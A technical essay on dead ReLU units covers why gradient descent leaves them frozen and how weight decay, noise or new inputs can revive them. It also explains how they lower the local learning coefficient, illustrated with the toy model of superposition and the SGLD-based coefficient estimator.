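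Given enough data, a Bayesian posterior puts almost no probability near a local maximum of the loss if better weights are available, but SGD can settle there whatever the size of the dataset, as long as the noise is strong enough. Chen and colleagues report that trained deep networks contain attractive invariant sets of vanishing or duplicate units. Their one-weight theorem assumes a smooth loss, though, so it does not directly cover a ReLU unit crossing into its dead region. The vanishing set also has lower dimension than weight space, whereas the dead region has full dimension, and the noise on the unit's weights is exactly zero throughout the dead region.

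### The frozen-unit theorem

Joudaki and colleagues state, as part of a theorem, that dead units stay dead. If a group of units is frozen, meaning that the slope f′(z) of each is zero on every input the network encounters, then gradient descent, stochastic or not, leaves their incoming weights fixed. The network can still learn, but it can move only within the part of weight space where those weights keep their current values.

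The gradient on every incoming weight has the slope as a factor, so it is zero when the slope is zero. Joudaki and colleagues call this argument self-explanatory and give a full proof only for duplicate units. They add that the result carries over to real training only if the region is flat. A finite step along the gradient stays within a flat region but can leave a curved one.

The targets affect only a different factor in that product, the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output. Changing the labels, or even the loss function, therefore gives the frozen unit no gradient. Joudaki and colleagues emphasise such traps, which come from the architecture and gradient descent, because the traps persist when the task changes, as it constantly does in reinforcement learning.

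The theorem assumes that a frozen unit stays saturated. For a first-layer unit trained on a fixed dataset with plain gradient descent, this follows because its weights and inputs don't change, so z doesn't change either. With momentum, the weights can keep moving for a while after the gradient vanishes. This usually takes the unit deeper into the dead region, but remaining momentum in the other direction could reactivate it.

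A dead unit in a deeper layer can revive without any change in its own weights. Suppose it has weights of 1 and −2 on two earlier units and no bias. While both earlier units output 1, its pre-activation z is −1. If training lowers the second unit's output to 0.3, z rises to 0.4 and the deeper unit switches on. The gradient that changes the earlier unit comes through other, live units, so new targets can revive a deep unit that receives no gradient itself. This cannot happen to a unit with no positive incoming weights and no positive bias.

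New inputs can also revive a unit. In the single-large-step example, a learning rate of 0.3 would have left a weight of 0.2 and a bias of −0.5. That unit is dead for all x between 0 and 1, but an input of 3 gives z = 0.1. At the original learning rate of 0.5, the weight ended at exactly zero, so no input can switch the unit on. Batch normalisation prevents some of these revivals because it cancels any overall shift or rescaling of a filter's z. Only a change in the shape of the distribution, such as a more extreme outlier, can then push the filter above zero.

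### Weight decay, noise and revival

Weight decay acts on dead units too, because it does not depend on the loss. At each step it multiplies the weights by a factor s slightly below 1. If it treats the bias in the same way, then after k steps a dead first-layer unit has

z = (sᵏw)·x + sᵏb = sᵏ(w·x + b)

Since sᵏ is positive, z keeps its sign on every input and the unit stays dead. With s = 0.999, a bias of −0.9 shrinks to about −0.33 after 1,000 steps but never reaches zero.

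This result depends on shrinking weights and biases in proportion. Many training set-ups exempt biases from weight decay, which can let a dead unit revive. For example, with a weight of −2, a bias of 1 and inputs between 1 and 2, z is never above −1, but once decay has more than halved the weight, z is positive at x = 1. Lasso can also revive a unit, because it shrinks all weights by the same amount instead of the same proportion. With weights of 3, −1, −1 and −1.5, no bias and an input of four ones, z is −0.5. If each weight moves towards zero by 1, z becomes 1.5. Adam can have a similar effect when the loss includes an L2 penalty, because it evens out the step sizes of weights that receive no other gradient.

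Weight decay also shrinks the outgoing weights, so under proportional decay a dead unit drifts towards the point where all its weights are zero, which is the vanishing set of Chen and colleagues. Sareen and colleagues note that dead and duplicate units are fixed points of some of the network's symmetries, and that gradient descent preserves such fixed points under any loss. For example, swapping two identical units changes nothing, so they receive the same gradient and stay identical. Rescaling a unit whose weights are all zero also changes nothing. But a typical dead ReLU unit has non-zero weights, which rescaling does change. It stays dead because its slope is zero, and symmetry explains its persistence only in the limit where all its weights reach zero.

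Random noise on all weights can revive a unit, but this may take a long time. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step needs roughly 8,000 steps to move a bias by 0.9. Replacing the weights outright is quicker. Continual backpropagation does this during training by repeatedly reinitialising little-used units. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network by plain SGD on a regression task whose target kept changing, then switched to continual backpropagation after 2.5 million samples. The loss, which had been rising, began to fall.

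Without such help, few units recover. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues compared the units dead at earlier points in their ResNet-18 runs with those dead later. The overlap was above 99% with Adam and about 75% by the end of training with SGD and momentum. With SGD, most revivals happened when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived units soon died again. These percentages may overstate how permanent death is, because the overlap measure divides by the size of the smaller group. If 100 units were dead and 50 of them revived while no others died, the overlap would still be 100%. The measure is reliable as long as the number of dead units is not falling.

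## What a dead unit does to the local learning coefficient

If a ReLU unit is off by a fixed margin on every input in a bounded set, small changes to any of its weights don't change the loss, and the network has the same local learning coefficient as it would without the unit. A live unit in its place can raise the coefficient by several points. Other kinds of surplus unit, such as duplicates, also let some weights change without affecting the loss, but they can still add to the coefficient.

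### Why a dead unit drops out

Suppose that every input x has length at most R, and that the unit's weighted sum z = w·x + b is at most −m on all of them, for some margin m > 0. If the weights change by Δw and the bias by Δb, then z rises by at most

‖Δw‖R + |Δb|

The unit stays off on every input as long as its pre-activation rises by less than m, its smallest distance below zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this holds whenever the combined change (Δw, Δb) is shorter than m/√(R² + 1), where R is the largest input norm, so the unit is dead throughout a ball of that radius. Its outgoing weights can take any value because they multiply zero.

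Within this region, the loss depends only on the network's other weights. Take a neighbourhood that combines a small ball in the other weights with a small ball in the unit's own weights. Whether a point's loss is within ε of the minimum then depends only on the other weights, so

V(ε) = C · V′(ε)

where V′(ε) is the corresponding volume for the network without the unit, and C is the volume of the ball in the unit's own weights. A constant factor changes neither the exponent λ nor the multiplicity, so both are the same as for the smaller network. The size of the margin affects only C. A narrow margin can mislead an estimate of λ, but it doesn't change λ itself.

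In a deeper layer, the unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier units, so they change with the earlier weights. If the network's inputs are bounded, a small enough change to all the weights shifts z by less than the margin on every input, so the argument still works. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, states the rule for networks of any depth. If a unit's output is zero on every input for all nearby weights, one can delete its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights before calculating the coefficient. Aoyagi's example is a unit with z = −x₁ − x₂ − 1 and nonnegative inputs.

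A fixed margin guarantees a flat neighbourhood only if the inputs are bounded. The inputs in that example have no upper limit, so the rule applies only because both weights are strictly negative. If the second weight were 0 instead of −1, z would still never exceed −1, but raising that weight to 0.001 would make the unit fire when x₁ = 0 and x₂ is above 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to the training loss, since a finite dataset is bounded. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* that adding dead units to a ReLU network at a minimum of its training loss always gives a minimum of the wider network.

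### Counting weights, and the baseline

A unit with 10 inputs and 5 outputs has 16 parameters, counting 10 incoming weights, a bias and 5 outgoing weights. Rescaling accounts for one flat direction, which leaves 15. A dead unit adds 0 to the local learning coefficient, while a live one adds 15/2 = 7.5 if nothing else about it is redundant and the loss is quadratic in those 15 directions. This is normally the most a live unit adds, because any further redundancy lowers the figure.

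Grigsby and colleagues reach the same count using functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the network's function. They expect a unit that is stably off to reduce it by the number of its incoming and outgoing weights, here 10 + 5 = 15. The bias adds one to this count and rescaling subtracts one, so the two cancel. They also describe a milder effect that occurs when two connected units are never active together. Small changes to the weight between them don't alter the function, because that weight carries a signal only when the receiving unit is off.

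*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) proves the weaker statement that a network with a stably silent unit can't reach the maximum functional dimension for its architecture. It also shows that in a randomly chosen network, a unit beyond the first hidden layer is stably silent with a probability of at least 1/2^(1+n), where n is the number of units in the layer before it. For n = 10, this lower bound is one in 2,048.

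A network with 100 such units in its hidden layer has 1,605 parameters, including 5 output biases. If no parameters were redundant, the coefficient would be half the parameter count, or 802.5. If all the units are live and rescaling is the only redundancy, it is 752.5. If 30 of the units are dead, it falls to 527.5.

A network built with only the 70 live units would also have a coefficient of 527.5. Dead units therefore lower the coefficient only relative to a network of the same size whose units are all live.

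For a Bayesian learner choosing between regions of the same weight space, the relevant comparison is with the all-live network. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a live unit that adds 7.5 to the coefficient must lower the loss by about 0.007 per example to offset this increase.

### One unit with a target of zero

A network with a single hidden unit shows how much depends on the way a function is represented. Let the network be

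f(x) = q ReLU(wx + b)

with x uniform on [−1, 1], and let the correct output always be zero. The loss is the mean squared output, L = q² M(w, b), where M is the average of ReLU(wx + b)² over the inputs.

The largest value of wx + b on the interval is b + |w|. If b is below −|w|, the unit is dead, M is zero, and the loss is zero for every q. For example, at w = 0.5 and b = −1, wx + b runs from −1.5 to −0.5. This leaves a margin of 0.5, so the unit stays dead as long as the change in (w, b) has Euclidean length less than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. A small enough ball around this point therefore has zero loss at every point, so V(ε) is constant and λ = 0.

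The network can also output zero with a live unit, if q = 0. At w = 1 and b = 0, M is 1/6, so the loss nearby is roughly q²/6. To keep the loss below a tolerance ε, q has to stay within about √(6ε) of zero, while w and b can move freely. Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the volume by a factor of 10, so λ = 1/2.

Both networks compute the same function, but the dead one has a local learning coefficient of 0 and the other has 1/2. With enough data, almost all of the posterior probability lies in the dead region, provided the prior covers it.

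The coefficient is also 0 on the edge of the dead region, where b = −|w|, because part of every small neighbourhood lies inside that region, and the volume of that part doesn't shrink when ε does. At w = b = 0, that part is a quarter of the neighbourhood.

### Zero weights without a dead region

A unit can output zero everywhere without having a dead region around it. Consider a network with one input, two units, no biases and outgoing weights fixed at 1:

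f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

Suppose the target is ReLU(x) and x is uniform on [−√6, √6], so that the mean of ReLU(x)² is 1. When both weights are positive, the mean squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The perfect solutions form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Between the endpoints both units are live, and at each endpoint one unit has a weight of zero.

That unit is silent on every input, but a positive weight would make it fire for x > 0 and a negative one for x < 0. Just past the end of the segment, where w₁ is negative, the error becomes w₁² + (w₂ − 1)², so the set of good weights ends in a half-disc of radius √ε, slightly wider than the strip along the segment. The half-disc adds about 0.8% to the strip's area at ε = 0.0001 and 0.08% at ε = 0.000001. This fraction goes to zero as ε does, so the exponent λ is 1/2 at the ends as well as in the middle.

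Suppose the model and the target each have one hidden layer and can take any vector as input. Suppose also that the target has no spare units and that each of its units has a different switching boundary. Then every surplus unit in the model has zero incoming weights, zero outgoing weights, or the same boundary as a unit that the target needs. In the last case, the units that share a boundary must together produce the target's change of slope across it.

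No unit in this list is dead throughout a neighbourhood of weights, because when inputs are unbounded, any unit with non-zero incoming weights fires on some of them. Almost all weight settings therefore contain no spare unit. When inputs are bounded, a unit's boundary can lie outside the data, with the unit active only on the side away from the data. The weights that produce such units fill a region of full dimension. In the one-unit example, if the prior is uniform on a cube centred on zero, the unit is dead for a quarter of all weight settings.

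### Dead, disconnected and duplicate units

Fukumizu and colleagues describe three ways to add a unit to a network without changing its function. The new unit can be inactive, active but disconnected from the next layer, or a duplicate of an existing unit, with the outgoing weights split between the two. The table shows how much each kind of unit adds to the local learning coefficient, with a needed unit for comparison. The values are for a unit with ten inputs, a bias and one output, in a network that fits the target exactly and has no other redundancy.

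| Unit | Added to λ on a fixed dataset | Added to λ under the population loss |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Dead, with a margin | 0 | 0 |
| Live, with an outgoing weight of zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Duplicate | 0 | 10/3 |

The disconnected unit's eleven incoming parameters are all free as long as its outgoing weight is zero, but the outgoing weight is not free. With five outputs instead of one, the unit would add 2.5 to the local learning coefficient.

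The duplicate unit behaves differently on a dataset than in the population. If two units switch on for the same training examples, their combined output on those examples depends only on a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ and a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. These sums contain eleven numbers, as many as a single unit needs, so the second unit adds nothing. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the boundaries of the two units can move slightly apart without changing any training output, provided no example lies exactly on the original boundary.

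Other inputs from the same source may fall between the separated boundaries. Take the target ReLU(x) again, with x uniform on [−1, 1], and represent it by two half-strength units whose boundaries have moved a distance t to either side of zero:

f(x) = ½ ReLU(x + t) + ½ ReLU(x − t)

The error is zero outside the interval from −t to t and of order t inside it, and the mean squared error is t³/12. A direction in which the loss grows cubically contributes 1/3 to the coefficient. With ten inputs, the boundary can tilt or shift in ten independent ways, which gives the 10/3 in the table. If the closest training example were 0.01 from zero, the training loss would be exactly flat for any t below 0.01.

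A duplicate unit raises the local learning coefficient more when the network has several outputs, even on a fixed dataset. Two units that always switch on together act as a small linear network on the inputs that activate them. Aoyagi's formula for linear networks implies that, with ten inputs and five outputs, a duplicate whose outgoing weights are proportional to the original's adds 2 to the coefficient.

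These figures assume a perfect fit. If the smaller network is at a minimum with nonzero error, only adding a dead unit is certain to preserve the minimum. Adding a disconnected live unit may not, because its outgoing weights still receive a gradient. Fukumizu and colleagues show that duplicating a unit can turn a minimum into a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions. Their result requires more than one output and some mild conditions. The local learning coefficient describes the neighbourhood of a minimum, so it doesn't straightforwardly apply to the wider network in either of these cases.

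Dead ReLU units also add less to the local learning coefficient than silent units with smooth activation functions. A tanh unit with zero incoming weights outputs zero, but any change to those weights affects the network's output unless the outgoing weights are zero too. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound for smooth activation functions at points where all the surplus units' weights are zero. The bound comes from counting terms whose degrees are the powers that appear in the activation function's Taylor series. The number of terms available at each degree is the number of distinct products of inputs of that degree, multiplied by the number of outputs. Terms are counted from the lowest degree up, and each adds one half to the bound. Their degrees can sum to at most the number of incoming weights on the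 surplus units, and there can be at most as many terms as those units have outgoing weights.

Take 97 surplus Swish units with two inputs, one output and no biases. Together they have 194 input weights. To bound what they add to the local learning coefficient, allot these weights to the terms of the Taylor expansion, lowest degree first, giving each term as many weights as its degree. This covers 2 terms of degree 1, 3 of degree 2, 5 of degree 4, 7 of degree 6 and 9 of degree 8, with enough left for 5.2 terms of degree 10. The total is 31.2 terms, and the bound is half of that, so the 97 units together add at most 15.6, or about 0.16 each. This is little compared with the 1.5 that a needed Swish unit would add, but 97 dead ReLU units would add exactly zero.

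To test a practical consequence of the difference, Fukumizu and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks with five hidden units to fit ten data points almost perfectly, added silent units, and then perturbed all the weights with random noise. Over 1,000 trials, the average error on new data grew with the number of added tanh units but not with the number of added ReLU units. This is expected, since small noise can't activate a ReLU unit that is well inside the flat region. But they placed the silent units there by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how far inside the region training would put them.

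### Dead units among other sources of degeneracy

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) identify three features of a network's internals that leave its weights free to vary: linear dependence between the activations in a layer, linear dependence between the gradients that flow back to that layer, and ReLU units that fire on exactly the same examples, which they call synchronized.

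A dead unit is an extreme case of both kinds of dependence. With 10 inputs and 5 outputs, it has 16 parameters, and all of them are free. The 5 outgoing weights are free because the unit's activation is zero on every example. The 10 incoming weights and the bias are free because the gradient at the unit's input is also zero on every example. A disconnected live unit has only the zero gradient, and a duplicate unit's activation depends linearly on that of the unit it copies.

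Bushnaq and colleagues warn that dependence between gradients may not leave parameters truly free to vary, because it guarantees only a zero second derivative of the loss. The weights of a unit that is dead by a margin are truly free, since small enough changes to them leave the loss exactly the same.

Dead units also meet the definition of synchronized units, since they all fire on the same (empty) set of examples. This can lead to double counting. For a synchronized group, Bushnaq and colleagues' formula adds a number of free directions equal to the square of the dimension that the group's weighted sums z span. For three dead units with independent weighted sums, it would add nine free directions to the 48 already counted for their weights and biases. But the units have only 48 such parameters, so one should leave dead units out of this part of the count.

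### A bound on the free energy

Nagayasu and Watanabe use dead units to bound the free energy of a ReLU network that is larger than it needs to be. They assume that a smaller ReLU network generates the data, with Gaussian noise added to its output. With one hidden layer, d inputs and M outputs, and H* hidden units in the true network, their result for bounded inputs is that the average free energy is at most

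nS + λ̄ log n + C, with λ̄ = ½[H*(d + 1) + M(H* + 1)]

Here S is the entropy of the outputs given the inputs, which is the lowest loss any model can reach, and C is a constant. The expression in square brackets is the number of parameters in the true network. λ̄ does not depend on the size of the model.

Nagayasu and Watanabe prove an upper bound on the free energy by integrating over only one region of weight space. The integrand is never negative, so leaving out the rest can only raise the free energy. In the region they keep, some of the model's units copy the true network to within about 1/√n in each weight, and negative biases keep the surplus units off. The surplus units' weights can vary over a fixed range.

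A ReLU never magnifies a difference between two inputs, so weight errors of order 1/√n produce output errors of the same order. The squared error is then of order 1/n, and n times the loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant. Each weight that has to match the true network contributes a factor of 1/√n to the volume of this region of weight space, while the surplus weights contribute only constants. The negative log of the volume therefore includes ½ log n for each weight that has to match.

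Suppose that the true network has 2 inputs, 3 hidden units and 1 output, and that the model has 100 hidden units. The true network has 3 × 3 + 4 = 13 parameters, so the bound λ̄ is 6.5, whereas half the model's 401 parameters is 200.5. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 units would raise the model's parameter count to 10,501 and leave the bound at 6.5. Three units in the extra layer would always be on and pass the signal forward, and the rest would be dead. A ReLU that is always on is linear, so the output layer can undo the extra layer's effect on the signal.

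For general inputs, which may be unbounded, negative biases aren't guaranteed to keep the 97 surplus units in the first hidden layer inactive, so the construction keeps their outgoing weights within 1/√n of zero. This adds 97 weights to the 13 and raises λ̄ to 110/2 = 55. Nagayasu and Watanabe remark that the general formula equals half the number of parameters in the data-generating network, but it also contains a term that grows with the width of the model. Their description fits the formula for bounded inputs, which gives 6.5.

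Both figures are upper bounds. The construction doesn't use the scaling symmetry of the three needed units. If that is their only symmetry, allowing for it reduces 6.5 to (13 − 3)/2 = 5.

The general bound of 55 is loose for Gaussian inputs, even though they are unbounded. If each surplus unit has a bias between −2 and −1 and an incoming weight vector of length less than 1/(2√log n), it fires only when a standard normal variable exceeds 2√log n. This has probability at most 1/n², so the unit's effect on the loss is negligible. The permitted range of incoming weights shrinks as n grows, but so slowly that the shrinkage adds only a multiple of log log n to the free energy. The coefficient of log n is therefore still at most 6.5.

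The bound applies to the free energy of the whole model under its prior. It holds because weight space contains a region where the surplus units are off, whether or not training reaches that region. A trained network whose 100 units all remain live and distinct could have a local coefficient far above 6.5.

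## An exact case: the toy model of superposition

Local learning coefficients are rarely known exactly, even for small networks. The toy model of superposition has only 18 weights and biases, and researchers have worked out the coefficients of several of its solutions. Two of these solutions represent the same five features and ignore a sixth. They differ in whether the sixth unit is dead, so comparing them isolates the effect of a dead unit on the coefficient.

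### Six features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the model to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions, which it can do by letting the features' vectors overlap. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and three co-authors, analyses a version with six features and two dimensions. Each input has a single active feature, picked at random, whose strength μ is uniform between 0 and 1. The other five entries are zero. The network compresses the input to a point in the plane and tries to reconstruct all six entries from it:

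f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column of two numbers for each feature, which we can picture as an arrow Wᵢ in the plane, and b contains six biases. Each arrow is used twice. When feature i is active, the network stores the point μWᵢ, and output j then computes

ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)

The ReLU units here are the outputs. Output i should return μ and the other five should return zero. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over inputs.

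Four arrows of length 1 at right angles, with biases of zero, reconstruct four features perfectly because no arrow has a positive dot product with another. A fifth arrow must form an acute angle with at least one of the others, so a feature also activates another feature's output. Negative biases suppress most of this interference.

In a k-gon solution, k arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular polygon and the remaining arrows have length zero. The arrows of the 5-gon are 72° apart and have length 1.170, and each of the five biases is −0.282. When one of its features is active at full strength, that feature's output is 1.37 − 0.28 = 1.09. The two neighbouring outputs are each 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14, and the two farther outputs are zero. The neighbouring outputs are also zero when the feature's strength is below 0.67, but so is the correct output when the strength is below 0.21.

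The arrows in the 6-gon are only 60° apart, so there is more interference to suppress, and the biases are −0.618. The 6-gon's mean squared error is about 0.048 whichever feature is active. The 5-gon's error is only 0.016 on each of its five features, but 1/3 on the one it does not represent.

### Three solutions and their coefficients

| Solution | Sixth output | Local learning coefficient | Loss |
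|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | silent | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | always 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | follows the sixth feature | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The coefficient is easiest to calculate for the 6-gon. The model has 18 parameters, 12 in W and 6 in b. Rotating all the arrows together leaves every dot product unchanged, which gives one flat direction. The usual ReLU scaling symmetry is absent because output units have no outgoing weights to compensate for a change in their incoming ones. The loss rises quadratically in the other 17 directions, so the coefficient is 17/2 = 8.5.

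The 5-gon has a sixth arrow of length zero and a negative sixth bias, so its sixth output is dead. The bias and the two entries of the sixth column can change freely, which removes three more directions and leaves 14/2 = 7.

The freedom of the column needs a separate argument because the column sets the point at which the network stores feature six, which affects every output, not only the sixth. If the column moves from zero to a small vector v, each of the other outputs becomes ReLU(μ v·Wⱼ − 0.282) when feature six is active. This is still zero as long as v·Wⱼ is below 0.282, which holds for all five outputs if v is shorter than 0.282/1.170 = 0.24. The sixth output also stays off if v·Wⱼ and ‖v‖² are both smaller than the size of its own bias, so a small enough v leaves every output unchanged.

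*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* includes an informal guide that allows the sixth column any length up to √0.282, or about 0.53. This limit is too high, because a column of length 0.5 parallel to a live arrow would have a dot product of 0.59 with it and would switch that output on. The paper's proof uses the tighter condition, so the coefficient of 7 is unaffected.

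The 4-gon lacks this margin. Two of its six outputs are dead, and their biases are free. But any movement of a dead output's column gives it a positive dot product with at least one live arrow. Because the four live outputs have biases of exactly zero, the corresponding output then responds to a feature it should ignore, and the loss rises. When units share weights, a dead unit's weights are free only if changing them does not raise the loss through the other units.

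In the 5⁺-gon, the sixth column is again zero but the sixth bias is 1/12. The correct sixth output is zero for five inputs in six and averages 1/2 for the rest, so its overall mean is 1/12. The mean is the best constant guess under squared error, and it lowers the loss by its square, 1/(4 × 36) = 1/144 ≈ 0.00694, compared with guessing zero. This is the difference between the first two losses in the table.

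An output that is always on has no free parameters. Moving its bias away from 1/12 raises the loss quadratically. Lengthening its column would let it respond to feature six, but it would also respond to the other five features, and when the column's length is near zero, that raises the loss more than responding to feature six lowers it. The only flat direction left is the rotation, so the coefficient is 17/2.

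The 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon thus represent the same five features equally well, and neither encodes the strength of the sixth. Their coefficients differ by 1.5 only because the sixth output is silent in the 5-gon and a nonzero constant in the 5⁺-gon. The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have the same coefficient, although the 6-gon represents an additional feature.

### The transition with sample size

A Bayesian learner weighs the 6-gon's lower loss against its higher coefficient. Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises the coefficient by 1.5, so the 6-gon should win once

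0.02055 n > 1.5 log n + 2.75

where n is the number of examples. The constant 2.75 comes from the prior, a standard normal distribution over the weights, which penalises the 6-gon for its longer arrows and larger biases. The two sides are equal at n = 601.

To test the prediction, Zhongtian Chen's team drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and classified each sample by its number of corners and positive biases. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. Some of the samples classified as 5-gons had a sixth arrow of non-zero length and a large negative bias, so the sampler did vary the weights that the dead output leaves free.

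The close agreement is partly luck. Without the constant, the predicted transition would be at about 445 examples, and an error of 1 in the constant would shift it by about 55. The constant does not come from the theory. Its estimate uses the prior at a single point for each solution, and for the 5-gon it sets the dead output's bias to zero, although any negative value would also work. The experiment is good evidence that the transition happens at several hundred examples, as the difference in coefficients implies, but weaker evidence for the exact number.

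By the same calculation, the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon are equally probable at about 1,600 examples. The 6-gon is already much more probable than both by then, so the 5⁺-gon is never the most probable of the three.

### Dead outputs during training

SGD also passes through these solutions. Zhongtian Chen's team trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting from a slightly perturbed 4-gon. The loss plateaued for long stretches between abrupt drops, and the estimated local learning coefficient jumped upwards at each drop.

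In one typical run, the network started with three outputs that tracked features, two that emitted constants and one that was dead, with a loss of 0.153. One of the constant outputs then began to track a feature, which lowered the loss to 0.104. Later the other did too, which produced the 5-gon, with a loss of 0.069. Separate estimates of the coefficient at these three solutions are 4.1, 5.8 and 7.7, with standard deviations between about 0.7 and 1.5. The last estimate is somewhat above the exact value of 7, but the coefficient clearly increases from each solution to the next.

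The dead output stayed dead throughout this run. In all but one of the transitions that *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* lists, an output that had emitted a constant starts to track a feature, and the number of dead outputs does not change. This is expected, because a dead output gets no gradient. The coefficient therefore rises as constant outputs take on features, and the number of dead outputs limits how far it can rise.

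The exception is a transition from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, in which the sixth output changes from silent to a nonzero constant. Presumably the output was still active on some inputs, and so not fully dead, when the network passed close to the 5-gon in those runs.

No training run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, even though the posterior favours the 6-gon at 1,000 examples. The paper suggests that the transition may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. Dead units provide a more specific explanation. In the 5-gon, no output responds when feature six is active, so neither the sixth column nor the sixth bias receives a gradient. Reviving the sixth output would not be enough, because in the 5⁺-gon that output is live but the network is at a minimum, and its loss would have to rise before it could reach the 6-gon. Even in posterior sampling with 4,000 examples, most chains started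 in the 5⁺-gon and rarely left.

### A real simplification, or where the bias fell

There is a good case that the dead output makes the network simpler. Near the 5-gon, the loss equals that of a model built for only five features, plus a constant. That smaller model has 15 parameters and one rotational symmetry, so its coefficient is also (15 − 1)/2 = 7. Among solutions without constant outputs, the estimated coefficient continues to fall with more dead outputs, from 5.3 with two to 3.0 with three, 1.7 with four, 1.0 with five and 0 with all six. Each additional dead output raises the loss by 1/18, because the network reconstructs one fewer feature.

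The 5⁺-gon has also learned the average value of the sixth feature, which the 5-gon has not. A Bayesian learner with fewer than about 1,600 examples has too little evidence to justify the extra parameters this takes. On this reading, the lower coefficient correctly reflects that the 5-gon contains less information about the data.

Learning an average takes only one number, but the coefficient rises by three halves. One half comes from the bias, and the other two halves come from the sixth column, which has to stay at zero so that the constant output doesn't react to the other features. In the 5-gon, the column does equally little for the reconstruction, but it isn't constrained to a particular value. Two thirds of the difference in the coefficient therefore comes from weights that represent nothing in either network.

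The dead output doesn't help the reconstruction either. With eight features, the 7-gon has a lower loss than the 8-gon (0.1145 compared with 0.1156), so it is better to leave one feature out and represent the rest more accurately than to include all eight. But the 7-gon's loss would fall by another 1/256 if the output for the ignored feature were a constant 1/16 instead of zero. For any number of features, an output with a zero column gives a lower loss when it equals the feature's average value than when it is zero.

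An output's initial bias can affect whether it ends up silent or constant. In *toy models of superposition 2*, Neubauer and Assis trained 4,000 networks with six features and two dimensions, half from a randomly perturbed 4-gon and half from a hexagon. Unlike in the original experiments, the features were either 0 or 1, and several could be active at once. Outputs that began with a large negative bias and a short arrow tended to stay dead. The randomly started networks often had at least one such output, which seemed to be the main reason their average loss was higher. For the sparsest data, the best solutions were all hexagons, but random starts seldom led to one. A few further runs suggested that training with a step size ten times larger would reach hexagons more often.

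Neubauer and Assis describe their project as unfinished and exploratory, and they didn't test the effect of changing only a dead output's starting bias. Still, their results are consistent with the transitions in the earlier runs, where dead outputs almost always stayed dead. In this model, a dead output in a network trained by gradient descent looks more like a by-product of the starting point than a simplification selected by training. The posterior samples are different, because the sampler could move between the 5-gon and the 6-gon at the relevant sample sizes and still sampled the 5-gon more often when data were scarce.

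### Beyond two dimensions

All six features in the small model are equally common and equally important, so only chance determines which one the network drops. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a network that compresses 20 features of steadily decreasing importance into five dimensions. When the inputs are dense, the network keeps the most important features, and as the inputs become sparser, it fits in more. A feature's absence from such a network can therefore be evidence about the task.

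Larger models may also leave some features out, without a clean division between those they represent and those they don't. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the model at general width with several features active at once. Depending on the data and the width, some features' vectors have zero or near-zero length even at the minimum of the loss. The count of three free parameters per dead output depends on that output being exactly silent and all the others having a margin, and a short vector alone guarantees neither.

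The toy model's most important limitation for studying idle units is that it has no spare ones. Each ReLU unit is an output with its own feature to reproduce, so silencing one always raises the loss, if only by 1/144 relative to a constant output. A surplus hidden unit in a wide network has no target of its own, so it can be dead without raising the loss.

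## Nearly dead units and what estimates of the coefficient see

A unit that is dead by a clear margin adds nothing to the local learning coefficient, while a unit that fires on one input in a million can add as much as any other. But researchers estimate the coefficient from a finite dataset, where the two units can look the same, so the estimate can be too low. It can also be too high, because the sampler moves the weights and may switch a dead unit on.

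### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by randomly perturbing the trained weights θ₀ and measuring how much the training loss rises on average. They draw weights θ with a probability density proportional to

exp( −(n/log n) Lₙ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² )

and then compute

λ̂ = (n/log n) · ( E[Lₙ(θ)] − Lₙ(θ₀) )

where E is the average over the samples. A Bayesian posterior would multiply the loss by n. Using n/log n instead, which physicists would call sampling at inverse temperature 1/log n, spreads the samples out as if there were only n/log n examples. For n = 10,000 that is about 1,086. Lau and colleagues chose this temperature because, by a result of Watanabe's, the average of nLₙ then matches the free energy in its leading terms.

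If the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, the average rise in loss under this density is λ log n/n. The formula multiplies this rise by n/log n, which recovers λ.

The second term in the exponent acts like a spring of strength γ, pulling the samples back towards θ₀ so that the sampler doesn't drift indefinitely along flat directions. Samples along an exactly flat direction have a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 1 for γ = 1 and 0.1 for γ = 100. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong. If γ is too small, the sampler can reach weights with a lower loss than θ₀, which may make the estimate negative. If γ is too large, the second term outweighs the loss and the samples no longer reflect the landscape.

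To draw the samples, SGLD repeats the step

θ ← θ − (δ/2) [ (n/log n) ∇L(θ) + γ(θ − θ₀) ] + noise

where ∇L is the gradient on a small batch, δ is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance δ in every weight. The noise reaches dead units too, unlike the gradient noise of ordinary training.

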